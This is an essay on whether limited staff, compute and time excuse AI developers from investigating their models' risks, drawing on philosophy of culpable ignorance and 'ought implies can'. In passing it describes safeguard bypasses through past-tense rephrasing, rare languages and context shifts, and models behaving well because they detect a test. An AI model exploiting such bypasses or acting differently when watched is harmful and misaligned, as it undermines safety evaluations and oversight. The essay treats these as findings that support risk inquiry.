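# Limited research budgets and the reasonable scope of AI risk inquiry

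## What a duty to investigate AI risks asks for

A duty to investigate is a moral or legal obligation to seek information about the harm that one's own activity may cause. Doctors have such a duty toward their patients, and drug makers toward the people who will take their drugs. Companies that build general-purpose AI models (models that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field) face a similar demand to find out what a model might do to people before they release it. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept this at least in outline. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

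The hard part of defining a duty to investigate AI risks is deciding how much investigation it requires. No developer has the researchers, computing power or time to look into every way a model could cause harm, so the duty cannot require that. The dispute is about how much less it should require.

### What risk inquiry consists of

Risk inquiry is any work that aims to find out whether and how an AI system could cause harm. Much of it starts with threat modelling, in which staff map out the steps that could lead to a harm, such as what a would-be attacker lacks and whether the model would supply it. Meta does this to anticipate misuse of its models. Researchers then run evaluations, giving the model a series of questions or scenarios and studying its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things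 that nobody assigned. Red-teaming is more hostile, with testers trying to get past a model's safeguards through misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this method at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Other researchers study the internal workings of models, or do alignment research, which looks for ways to make a model behave as people intend and, along the way, finds where it does not.

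Developers use the findings to decide how to train and release their models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds its model very capable in biology may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public, and one that finds its model lying may disclose this or postpone the release.

This work takes skilled people, compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs models) and time before release. When OpenAI assessed the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, it combined automated benchmarks with assessments by experts. The benchmarks mostly use compute, while the assessments depend on experts, who are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the evaluation field has only a few dozen organisations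 worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, the founder of a British safety consultancy, added that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. A developer looking for a biologist who can also test a language model and has no ties to the industry therefore has very few candidates.

Compute shortages are most visible outside the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has disclosed that it uses companies' products without paying for all the compute it consumes, and that this gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Outsiders cannot afford some kinds of research at all. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an independent group cannot retrain it with one thing changed to see what difference the change makes. Developers have far more compute but also more uses for it, and chip time spent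 on safety tests is unavailable for serving customers or building the next model.

Time is the easiest shortage to measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its public release. It got four and narrowed its assessment. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio's case does not seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a legal minimum testing period before a company may use a new model even internally. The minimum would start at ten calendar days and possibly rise to 90,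 partly because problems that involve memory, long tasks or large groups of AI agents are hard to bring out in a short test.

### Why the list of possible harms never closes

More people, chips and time would reduce the number of unexamined risks but not eliminate them. A ladder maker can list the ways a ladder hurts people and test for each, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, because people put it to an enormous range of uses, and each use brings its own risks. Bengio and colleagues give this as the reason testing before release cannot anticipate every failure.

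Researchers have already found an odd assortment of failures. A safeguard that blocks a harmful request may let it through if the user rephrases it in the past tense or writes it in a language that was uncommon in the training data. In one study, researchers adjusted models to sound warm and empathetic, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of the original models, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

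Even if a tester varies only the wording, trying 1,000 harmful requests in 50 languages with 20 phrasings each takes a million prompts. A computer can run that many, but it only tries phrasings that a person or program has come up with, and nobody tests the past tense until it occurs to them that tense might matter. Long conversations are harder to test than single prompts because, as Kumari points out, a model may answer properly at first and then give harmful information after the user has shifted the context. Models that use tools or work alongside other models add more sources of variation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

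Even a completed test may be inconclusive. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a model may behave well because it is being tested.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, considers the evidence fairly strong that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal. But any finite amount of inquiry will leave unknown risks, which are possible harms whose probability, size or existence nobody has established. Even the most careful developer will leave something unchecked, so doing so is not by itself grounds for blame.

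### When not knowing is a fault

Saying that a developer did not know about a risk becomes an accusation if there is reason to think the developer should have checked for it. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, which means not knowing something one should have found out, so that the ignorance does not excuse the harm.

Suppose two doctors each prescribe a drug to a patient who turns out to be allergic to it, and both patients fall ill. One doctor asked about allergies and read the patient's records first, but the other did neither. Checking would have turned up nothing in either case, because the allergy was not in the records and the patient could not have mentioned it. Although both doctors were ignorant of the same fact, most people would excuse the one who checked and not the one who didn't bother.

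The careless doctor is at fault for not looking, rather than for not knowing, because she would not have known even if she had done everything properly. How much of the patient's illness to hold against her is a further question, given that looking would have changed nothing. This distinction is useful for AI because it is often impossible to say afterwards what a test that nobody ran would have found. If the doctors are a fair guide, a developer that looked properly has an excuse even if it missed the harm, but one that did not look cannot clear itself by pointing out that the test might have found nothing.

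There is less agreement on when people are to blame for not looking. Levy (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance*, defends the strict view that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they passed up a chance to learn more while judging that they ought to take it, since nobody can reasonably expect them to take a step they see no need for. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, examines the philosopher Gideon Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient because she failed to double-check the chart. If she knew she ought to check and decided not to, she is to blame. If she forgot to check, the strict view excuses her unless she forgot because she had earlier knowingly neglected a precaution, such as asking a colleague to remind her. Most wrongdoing probably involves no such knowing neglect, so the strict view implies that we are rarely justified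 in blaming anyone. Rosen accepts this consequence, but Rudy rejects the strict view because of it and holds the surgeon responsible if she was capable of remembering and nothing serious got in the way.

Rudy's view is one of several broader views, many of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Some philosophers trace the fault to vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Others, whom Wieland (2020) groups as attributionists in *Ethics of ignorance*, trace it to a lack of moral concern. On these views, people can be blameworthy without ever having noticed that there was something to check. A middle position still requires awareness, but believing that there is a real risk of doing wrong is enough.

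Someone who says "we could not afford to test for that" admits to having thought of the test, so the forgetful surgeon is a poor comparison. For Levy, blame depends on whether the people who dropped the test judged, at the time, that they ought to run it. If they sincerely thought it was not worth the money, they are excused on this strict view, however bad their reasons. That seems hard to accept when the company's revenue depends on the answer. The strict view may be right about individual guilt and still be a bad rule for organisations, which can write checklists and hire people whose job is to notice things. A more usable standard for them is what a reasonable developer would have looked into.

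That standard's weakness is its vagueness. Wieland observes that a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" has too little detail to help anyone. Biebel (2023), in *Reasonable standards and exculpating moral ignorance*, is a little more specific. The standard must not demand extraordinary feats from ordinary people, but it must not be so easy that people who make obvious mistakes still pass. Between these limits, the effort required depends on the situation and on what is at risk if one is wrong. A baseball umpire who misjudges a close pitch has done nothing wrong merely because he would have called it differently from another angle. But a home buyer who signs before the inspection report arrives, and then discovers a serious flaw in the house, has done something wrong.

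Biebel also thinks that a doctor need not test for an allergy when nothing suggests one. Developers can rely on this reasoning less than doctors can, because they know they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. They therefore always have a reason to suspect unexpected behaviours, but they often have no hint of where to look.

### What a plea of limited budget leaves open

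A developer who says "we did not have the budget to look into that" may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of answer. The three are easier to see in the case of a doctor who has ten minutes for each patient.

A doctor who says she has only ten minutes with a patient might mean that this removes her duty to investigate. The principle that "ought implies can", meaning that a person is obliged to do something only if able to do it, has long been disputed. But even if it is true, it excuses her only from what she can't do, such as taking a full medical history. She can still ask whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. AI developers are nearly always in a similar position, able to examine some risks but not all of them.

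A doctor might also accept the duty but say she did as much as it requires in ten minutes. The question is then how much she should have asked and what she should have asked first, and the short appointment alone doesn't settle it. She should ask about a penicillin allergy before prescribing penicillin. If she spent the time on the patient's childhood illnesses instead, the lack of time doesn't excuse her. SecureBio faced a similar choice when it had four days with Astra and had to decide what to leave out.

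Finally, the doctor might mean that she did not choose the ten-minute limit. If the clinic's owner set it to fit in more patients, it is a choice for the owner but a constraint for the doctor, who could not have removed it without unreasonable sacrifice. If she owns the clinic, she caused the inability she offers as an excuse. The same distinction applies to the four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. That makes the short period a plausible excuse for SecureBio and a weaker one for OpenAI.

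A developer may reply that delaying a release for more testing could lose it customers to a less cautious rival, and Bengio and colleagues treat this pressure as a real obstacle to safety work. Checking this reply takes different evidence from checking whether the money ran out: what the delay would have cost, what else the company was spending on, and whether it tried to loosen the limit before invoking it.

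## Whether lack of means cancels the duty

A developer that pleads a lack of means can rest its case on the principle that ought implies can. The argument is short:

1. One ought to do something only if one can do it.
2. This developer cannot investigate every way its model could cause harm.
3. So it is not true that this developer ought to investigate every way its model could cause harm.

No developer can investigate everything, so anyone who accepts that a duty requires the ability to fulfill it must accept that no developer has a duty to investigate everything. But this does little to excuse a developer, since hardly anyone thinks developers ought to investigate everything. To show that it had no duty to investigate more than it did, a developer would have to argue that it could not have investigated more. That claim depends on the particular company's staff, chips and deadlines, and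 it is usually false, because a company that has run nine tests can generally run a tenth.

Lack of means does not excuse a developer from examining any particular risk, even when it has reached its limit. Suppose it knows of ten risks and has the people to examine four. It could examine any one of the ten, so it cannot claim inability as its reason for skipping a particular one. It cannot examine more than four, but there are 210 ways to pick four risks out of ten, and the principle that lack of means cancels a duty does not help it choose between them.

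If the developer ought to examine each of the ten risks, it seems to follow that it ought to examine all ten, which it cannot do. Someone who wants to keep the principle can answer that the ten separate duties never all held at once, and that the real duty is to examine a well-chosen four. Similarly, a lifeguard who can reach either of two drowning swimmers but not both has a duty to save one of them, and her inability to save both does not excuse her from that duty.

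Arguments about foreign aid have the same structure. Nobody can end world hunger alone, and Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that individuals therefore cannot have a duty to end it. But on the view Buckwalter describes, the most that morality can require a person to give is all she is able to give, and for most people that is far more than they give now. Likewise, a developer could give up nearly all its other work to investigate AI risks before it reached the limit of its ability. If that seems too much to ask, the reason must be how much the developer would have to give up, because it is able to do it.

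### Four meanings of "can"

"We can't run another test" more often means that the company lacks the people, chips or time than that the test is physically impossible. The company might have had those resources if it had planned differently, for instance by hiring a biologist last year. A test that is beyond one employee or one small evaluator may also be well within reach of the whole company, or of several companies that share their results.

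The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a social worker whose underfunded department has given her more than 150 cases. A foster child in her care dies a preventable death. She had no reasonable way of knowing about the danger, and no reasonable reorganisation of the department, at its level of funding, would have given her one. Goldberg holds that she should have known all the same. Scheall and Crutchfield, in *The Priority of the Epistemic*, disagree, because only luck could have led her to the right file in time. They argue that her inability excuses her but does not by itself excuse the government she works for, which failed if its officials could have organised the department so that she would find out.

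The argument from inability works only if "can" means the same thing throughout. No developer can investigate everything in any sense of "can", so the argument against a duty to investigate everything can rely on the loosest sense, physical possibility. Few people would dispute that a duty must be physically possible to fulfill.

A developer's claim that it cannot investigate AI risk more than it does now is false if "can" means physically possible, and usually false if "can" includes what the developer could have done with better planning. The claim is most likely to be true if "can" means "can with the people and chips already assigned to this work". But then the principle that "ought" implies "can" has to use the same meaning, so that a company ought to do only what it can do with the resources it has already assigned. Hardly anyone would accept that, because a restaurant could then cancel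 its duty to keep a clean kitchen by employing no cleaners. The argument sounds convincing because "can" has a plausible meaning in the principle and a narrower one in the developer's claim.

Present resources can still be the right standard for judging someone who did not set the limit on them, such as the employed doctor who has ten minutes for each patient, or SecureBio, which had four days.

### Ignorance as a kind of inability

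Scheall and Crutchfield have a more general reason for excusing the social worker. They claim that what people do not know determines which options they have, and therefore which duties they can have. They use the term "epistemic burden" for all the facts and know-how a person still lacks and would need to achieve a goal deliberately rather than by luck.

One of their arguments appeals to introspection. When a car breaks down, a driver who knows nothing about cars thinks about which mechanic to call, and repairing the engine herself does not occur to her as a serious option. Options that seem to require impossible amounts of knowledge drop out before people consciously choose. Since nobody can have a duty to do something that is not an option, ignorance limits duty.

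They also argue from the meaning of "can". If "can" meant only "possibly can", they say, anything physically possible might be a duty, including letting oneself be flayed alive. This objection is weak, because the principle makes possibility necessary for duty, and it doesn't follow that anything possible might be a duty. Their point about luck is better. A stranger might open a safe by guessing the combination, but it would be odd to tell him that he ought to open it. If the principle is meant to guide choices, "can" has to mean "can on purpose", which requires knowing enough or being able to learn enough.

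A later paper by Scheall and Crutchfield (2025), *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, makes this a matter of degree. People who know nothing about a goal or how to reach it have no duty to reach it. People who know a little have a duty only as far as their knowledge goes, and only people who know everything they need can have an unqualified duty. An ordinary citizen, for example, has no unqualified duty to bring about world peace but might have a duty to contribute in whatever ways she knows how.

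Risk inquiry is an awkward case for this claim because its purpose is to remove ignorance. Everyone who investigates a question is ignorant of the answer, so if that ignorance cancelled the duty, nobody could have a duty to investigate. Scheall and Crutchfield avoid this result because they count what a person can learn as well as what she knows. They say it can be true that someone should have known something if she could have learned it deliberately. They also report experiments in which participants tended to withdraw the judgement that a person ought to know a basic fact, such as who the first American president was, when the person had no way of learning it.

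A developer may not know whether its model would help someone make a poison, but it knows how to find out, by asking the model and having a chemist read the answers. The duty to investigate could be cancelled only if the developer didn't know how to investigate, and for many of the risks that worry people most, developers know at least roughly how.

Developers lack the means to find some risks deliberately, as with the past-tense loophole before anyone had thought of tense. A developer could still have paid people to try strange phrasings, since one can carry out such a search on purpose even though its success depends partly on luck. Scheall and Crutchfield's sliding scale would then allow a duty to search but not a duty to find. The scale also separates reasonable demands from unreasonable ones. Scheall and Crutchfield deny that a chief executive in a dying industry has any duty to make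 the profits her shareholders insist on when nobody knows how to make them. A demand that a developer prove its model completely safe is similar, since nobody knows how to do that either.

Scheall and Crutchfield's view has a weakness where people are incurious. In *The Priority of the Epistemic* they concede that, strictly, options depend on how people judge their own ignorance. A manager who wrongly assumes that her company can't run a test would then have no duty to run it, while a better-informed colleague would. Scheall and Crutchfield can reply that she had a duty to learn that the test was possible, if she could have learned that deliberately. But it may never have occurred to her to ask, so it is doubtful that she had that duty either. This is close to Levy's strict view of blame, and it is a bad rule for companies for the same reason.

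Not everyone agrees that ignorance of what to do amounts to inability. Some moral theories hold that people ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best, whether or not they can tell what that is. Critics reply that nobody can do what is best without knowing what it is. Andrić (2016) discusses this "ignorance-induced inability" and argues that such theories are compatible with the principle that ought implies can. The example of the stranger at the safe supports both sides to some extent, because he can turn the dial to each of the right numbers but cannot open the safe at will.

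After a harm has come to light, "they could have tested for that" is often true only in the sense that a stranger could open a safe by dialling the right combination. Any engineer could have typed the prompt that exposed the flaw, but no one knew which prompt it was. This is a good defence for a developer that searched sensibly, but not for one that had been told which prompts to try.

### People who make themselves unable

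The principle that people ought to do something only if they can looks least plausible when they cause their own inability. Adams promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he would rather not go and stays home until 11:45, when he can no longer get there in time. If the principle holds, it is then no longer true that he ought to meet Brown at noon, so he has escaped his duty by staying home.

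Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that people who make themselves unable to keep a promise still ought to keep it, and he rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". He accepted only a weaker link, that "ought" conversationally implies "can", as he and his co-authors recall in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016). When someone says "you ought to leave now", listeners normally assume that leaving is possible, since there is no point in advising people to do the impossible. But this assumption comes from the conversation, not from the meaning of "ought", so it can lapse. When Brown complains at 11:45 that Adams ought to be meeting him at noon, he is not giving advice, so he need not be assuming that Adams can still get there.

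Defenders of the principle reply that Adams broke his duty earlier, by not leaving at 11:30, when he could still have kept his promise. After that he no longer has a duty to be at the restaurant at noon, but he is to blame for not being there, and he has new duties that he can fulfil, such as ringing Brown and apologising. On this reply, nobody escapes blame through self-caused inability, meaning inability that results from one's own earlier avoidable decision. The reply does make our talk slightly awkward, because at 11:45 Brown may say that Adams ought to have left but not that he ought to come. That problem seems minor, and the reply looks sound.

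Both sides blame Adams, but their views require an accuser to show different things. If Adams still has the duty once he can't fulfill it, the accuser only has to point out that he is not at the restaurant. If he broke the duty earlier, the accuser has to identify a time when he could still have acted and show that he knew or should have known what would follow.

When someone makes himself unable to keep a lunch appointment, the earlier breach is easy to identify, because he knew where he had to be and when. This is harder with duties to investigate. Suppose a surgeon plans to operate on Friday and needs a blood test that takes three days. On Thursday she can no longer get the result in time. If she knew on Monday that she would need the test, she broke her duty by not ordering it then. If the need became apparent only on Thursday, she did not. Whether there was a breach therefore depends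 on what a careful person would have foreseen. A surgeon can foresee the need for standard tests, and a developer that plans to release a new model can foresee that someone will have to test it, even if nobody can yet say for what. Whether a company is at fault when its own budget leaves it unable to test depends on what else it could have done with the money.

Adams wanted to miss lunch, but people more often lose an ability as a side effect of doing something else. The surgeon, for example, may have spent Monday with other patients. Her inability would still be self-caused, but whether she was at fault would depend on whether she was right to see them instead. She may have been, if they needed her more than this patient needed the test.

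### What people say about impossible duties

Many philosophers have defended the principle that "ought" implies "can" as part of what "ought" ordinarily means, a claim that can be tested. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), Buckwalter and Turri reported eight experiments with American participants recruited online, about 40 for each version of a story. In one story, Walter promises to pick Brown up from the airport but has a serious car accident that day and is physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements pairing "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty percent chose "obligated" but "not able". All of them agreed that he was literally unable to go.

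Buckwalter and Turri found similar results when they changed the story. When a lifeguard could reach only one of two drowning swimmers, 93 percent of participants said that she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. When a man whose legs had been paralysed since birth saw a girl drowning, 95 percent said that he ought to save her but could not. Participants did not say "obligated" merely out of habit. In another version with sudden paralysis, 78 percent said that the man had a moral obligation he was unable to fulfil, but 74 percent of those who answered about a legal obligation said that he had none. Participants judged blame differently from moral obligation. When asked whether Walter was blameworthy, 97 percent said that he was unable to go and not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

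In another version, clinical depression rather than an accident kept Walter from the airport. Although the story stated that he was psychologically unable to go, only 32 percent of participants agreed that he was literally unable, and average blame rose from about 2 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. People who accept inability as an excuse may still not believe that someone was unable, and a company that says it had no money for testing should expect similar doubts.

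The story of Adams and the missed lunch comes from an experiment by Chituc, Henne and colleagues, *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016). Participants read it alongside a version in which Adams sets off on time but his car breaks down. They then rated from −50 to 50 how far they agreed that, at 11:45, it was still true that he ought to meet Brown at noon. Of the responses, 68 percent disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60 percent agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. He could not get there in either version, so his fault seems to have made the difference. Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers, told The Duke Chronicle in *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) that many people find it unfair to say that someone ought to do the impossible, but "I think that's the way morality is."

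Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording of the answers had produced Buckwalter and Turri's results. Someone who chooses "obligated, but not able" may be summarising the story, in which Walter takes on an obligation and then becomes unable to fulfil it. They gave 123 people the airport story with differently worded answers. With the original options, 88 percent chose "obligated, but not able". When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 5 percent chose the first and 88 percent the second. Putting the inability first in the original sentences split the answers almost evenly. In another study, they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation after the accident, and 23 said no.

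Kurthy and colleagues then ran four studies with clearer questions, which asked whether the person was still obligated under the circumstances. This time 126 of 127 people said that Walter was not. The share who said "not obligated" was 86 percent for a playground worker whom sudden paralysis kept from removing broken glass, 79 percent for the lifeguard, and 73 percent for a paralysed man who sees a girl drowning. Some participants in the playground study saw the options without a phrase like "because he is unable", which could suggest the answer, and 84 percent of them still said that the worker was not obligated.

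Most of those who thought the lifeguard was still obligated to rescue both swimmers explained that she should at least try, or should save one and then go back for the other. They were insisting on the part of the duty she might still be able to carry out. A developer that cannot investigate everything likewise keeps the part of its duty that it might still be able to carry out.

The follow-up does not answer everything in the earlier work. Buckwalter and Turri included the man with lifelong paralysis because he had never been able to swim to the girl, so participants could not have meant that he was obligated until he lost the ability. Kurthy and colleagues did not repeat that version. They also allow that their own participants may have denied that Walter was obligated out of sympathy, because they did not want to hold anything against him. They limit their conclusion to inability that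 people have not brought on themselves. They think the story of Adams may have confused participants, since it is odd to make oneself unable to meet a friend without telling him, but they did not test this explanation.

The teams largely agree that people blame someone who arranged to be unable to act, but not someone who is unable through no fault of his own. They disagree about whether the duty itself survives, and why. Chituc and colleagues found in one experiment that people's "ought" answers correlated with their blame answers (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match) and hardly at all with their answers about ability (0.07). When Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed a later experiment by the same team, they found that the "ought" answers correlated with both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32). These correlations are too modest and inconsistent to settle whether people lift a duty because it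 is impossible to fulfil or because the person seems blameless.

Surveys bear on the principle only if it is supposed to be true because of what its words mean. Henne and colleagues compare it with the claim that bachelors are male. If most competent speakers were happy to call a woman a bachelor, being male could not be part of what the word means. Similarly, when people knowingly say that Adams ought to do what he cannot do, that is evidence that "ought" does not contain "can". The evidence is not strong, since 40 percent of participants did not say so. It also does not count against other arguments for the principle. Some philosophers base it on the purpose of deliberation, since there is no point in considering whether to do something impossible. Henne and colleagues admit that their data may not refute this kind of argument, although they think it fails on other grounds. A majority can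 also be wrong about morality, as it often has been.

These stories are also very different from the situation of a company with a budget. Discussing *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability* with the University of Waterloo, Buckwalter said that for most people, learning that a nation cannot take in more refugees does not settle what it ought to do, but that is a guess about nations from experiments about drivers and lifeguards. *Inability and Obligation in Intellectual Evaluation* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2018) is the closest work to risk inquiry. Its four experiments found that people can hold others responsible for believing things that they are unable to believe, but believing something is different from investigating it. Most of the characters in these stories also have no alternative that would prevent the harm. The paralysed man can only watch the girl drown.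 A developer that lacks the means to test its model can still decide not to release it, as the shipowner in the philosopher W. K. Clifford's famous example could have kept his doubtful ship in port.

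## Investigating or holding back a system

W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay on when people have a right to believe something, describes a shipowner who is about to send a shipload of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He could keep her in port, and he wonders whether he should have her overhauled at great expense. But he talks himself out of it by reasoning that she has come through many storms, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

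Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. He would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since then "he would only have been not found out". By the same reasoning, the doctor who never asked about allergies is also guilty.

Later in the essay Clifford imagines a busy man who objects that he has no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge of certain questions. Clifford answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." He doesn't dispute that the man is busy, but nobody is forcing the man to have an opinion, so being busy is a reason to go without one.

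Clifford was writing about belief, while a duty to investigate concerns what people do. He saw that someone might fault the owner for sending the ship rather than for thinking her sound, and he agreed with this as far as it went. Even a man with a fixed belief can choose whether to act on it, so feeling certain does not release him from investigating. Applied to sailing instead of believing, Clifford's reply to the busy man implies that an owner who has no time to inspect his ship should not send her out.

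### Two ways to comply

The general rule is that anyone whose activity may seriously harm others should either investigate it enough or not go ahead with it. A person who cannot do one of these may still be able to do the other. How much investigation is enough is a separate question.

Similarly, people must either pass a driving test or not drive. Someone who cannot afford lessons is unable to pass, but that does not permit her to drive untrained, because she can take the bus.

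The principle that ought implies can does not release someone from a duty to do A or B if she can still do one of them. If she can't do A, she ought to do B. A developer that says it lacked the staff to test its model has therefore given a reason not to release the model yet. To show that its duty to investigate or wait had lapsed, it would have to show that it could do neither.

This also makes fault easier to establish. An accuser can ask why the surgeon operated on Friday without a blood test, and doesn't need to ask who failed to order it on Monday.

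A surgeon sometimes has a good reason for not waiting, such as that the patient would have died by Saturday. She could still have waited, so her defence is that waiting would have been worse. Being unable to hold back is rarer, and usually results from having already gone ahead. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't get them back from everyone who copied them, so it can only hold the model back before publication.

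### What waiting costs

Clifford's emigrants were leaving for better times elsewhere. If they were fleeing a famine, waiting a month for repairs might have killed more of them than sailing in a leaky ship. Holding back an AI system can also deprive people of something they need. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety rules can reduce a product's benefits as well as its harms. He gives the example of medicine, where he says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, partly because the system is based on the assumption that most candidates don't work and are often unsafe.

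This objection is serious, but it is different from a claim of inability. A developer that raises it has to say who would lose what from the delay, and weigh that against the harm it has not ruled out. The public loses very little if a slightly better writing assistant is delayed by three weeks. It also matters who would bear the risk. The emigrants could have decided for themselves whether to sail if the owner had told them about the ship, but people whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk.

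The psychologist and philosopher William James made a related argument against Clifford. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, Clifford's essay helped to prompt James's "The Will to Believe" twenty years later. James argued that some choices are forced, so that declining to decide has the same effect as deciding one way. Waiting is therefore not automatically innocent. A sick man who puts off a treatment until he is sure it works has, for the time being, refused it.

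Clifford was less rigid about this than his reputation suggests. He thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting is how they get the evidence. The shipowner in his example could have sent the ship along the coast with a crew who knew its condition. A developer can similarly give a model to a few hundred informed users, without letting it act on the internet, and observe the results. The developer would be proceeding a little in order to investigate, which seems a fair way to comply if the trial is small enough that its failures would be tolerable. Such trials will miss harms that appear only with millions of users.

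A duty to investigate a system "enough" does not require a complete investigation, which critics point out nobody ever carries out. A ship's surveyor does not test every rivet, and requiring that would amount to a ban on shipping. But "enough" still needs to be defined. Like Biebel, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher makes the effort required depend on what is at stake. A developer would then owe much less scrutiny to a tool that suggests titles for holiday photographs than to a model that can provide detailed information about viruses.

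People may not know what is at stake. Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, calls this deep ignorance, a term she takes from Alexander Guerrero. Someone who has no idea that a purchase could harm anybody cannot match her inquiries to the size of the harm, so Hartford concludes that people must also make some effort to find out whether anything is at stake. AI developers are only partly ignorant in this sense. Amodei proposes compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers, so developers know of some areas where the stakes are high. For harms that nobody has thought of, developers can only be obliged to search in a general way.

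### Fair in each case and crushing in total

Hartford's larger worry is that a duty to investigate becomes unbearable when everything it covers is added together. She begins with Bob, whose factory releases large amounts of waste. If Bob never investigates and the neighbours fall ill, nobody will accept his ignorance as an excuse. He is also not excused if he commissions a study that comes close to a consensus that the waste is toxic, then focuses on its few inconsistencies to save money.

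Samuel buys vegetables without knowing that slaves harvested them. If he could have found this out in a few minutes, it seems he should have. But he also buys shoes and a phone, votes, makes jokes and drives a car, and a few minutes' reading might reveal something wrong with any of these. A duty to check is fair in each case, but checking everything would take up his whole life. If we reduce the duty to something he can live with, we have to excuse him in some cases where he could easily have known.

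Hartford considers several ways out of this dilemma and rejects them all. The principle that "ought implies can" does little to excuse Samuel, for the same reason that it does little to excuse people who could donate more to foreign aid. Letting other concerns take priority doesn't settle the matter either. If only morally weightier concerns count, hardly anything in an ordinary day qualifies, and if living one's own life counts, Bob may be excused too. She also considers excusing anyone who has learned enough overall for not learning the rest. But Samuel's knowledge of the endangered leopard toad seems a poor excuse for buying the vegetables, and nobody could review everything he knows to judge him. She ends up doubting that we can reliably tell excusable from inexcusable ignorance when information is so plentiful.

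Vanderheiden (2015), in *The Obligation to Know*, is more hopeful. Starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that people now hear a thousand cries for help every day, he argues for a limited obligation. People need not know everything available, but they must make reasonable efforts to learn about their own part in harmful practices, and greater efforts where more is at stake. Only those who have made sufficient efforts can plead ignorance. What people should know depends on what they do. Someone who works in food service, for example, should know about the dietary rules of local religious minorities, while other people need not. This account is sensible, but it does not establish when Samuel may stop reading. Hartford points out that Vanderheiden sets the limit close to the most a person can take in, so her problem remains.

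One half of the dilemma applies easily to companies. Suppose a developer can think of 10,000 tests, each of which would take an expert one day. Running them all would take one person about 45 years. After an accident, someone could point to the test that would have caught the fault and fairly ask why the company didn't spend a day on it. Someone could make the same complaint about any of the other tests, so a standard that upheld every such complaint would require all 45 years of work.

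The other half applies less well to a company, which has options that Samuel lacks. He has to eat this week, whatever he has found out about vegetables, while a developer can hire more people and postpone a release until it has done more of the work. Vanderheiden argues that large organisations have narrower grounds for pleading ignorance than individuals, because they can process far more information. He says no state could reasonably claim not to know about its part in climate change after the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1990, but it would be odd to blame an ordinary citizen for not having read the report that year.

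Companies can also let outsiders inspect the total. A developer can record which risks it examined, which it left out and why, so that an outsider can judge whether the selection was sensible, whereas nobody can audit Samuel's general knowledge. That removes Hartford's practical objection to judging by the total. Her point about the toad still holds, since a large testing programme aimed at trivial risks would not excuse a developer for ignoring a grave one.

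A person injured by a fault that the company reasonably decided not to test for may find this little comfort. Vanderheiden draws here on Talbot Page, who compares a firm that releases a chemical of uncertain toxicity to someone betting on a horse. Losing the bet is not in itself blameworthy, but the firm should still pay for the damage, partly because this gives it a reason to find out more beforehand. Blame can then depend on the whole programme of investigation, while compensation depends on the injury.

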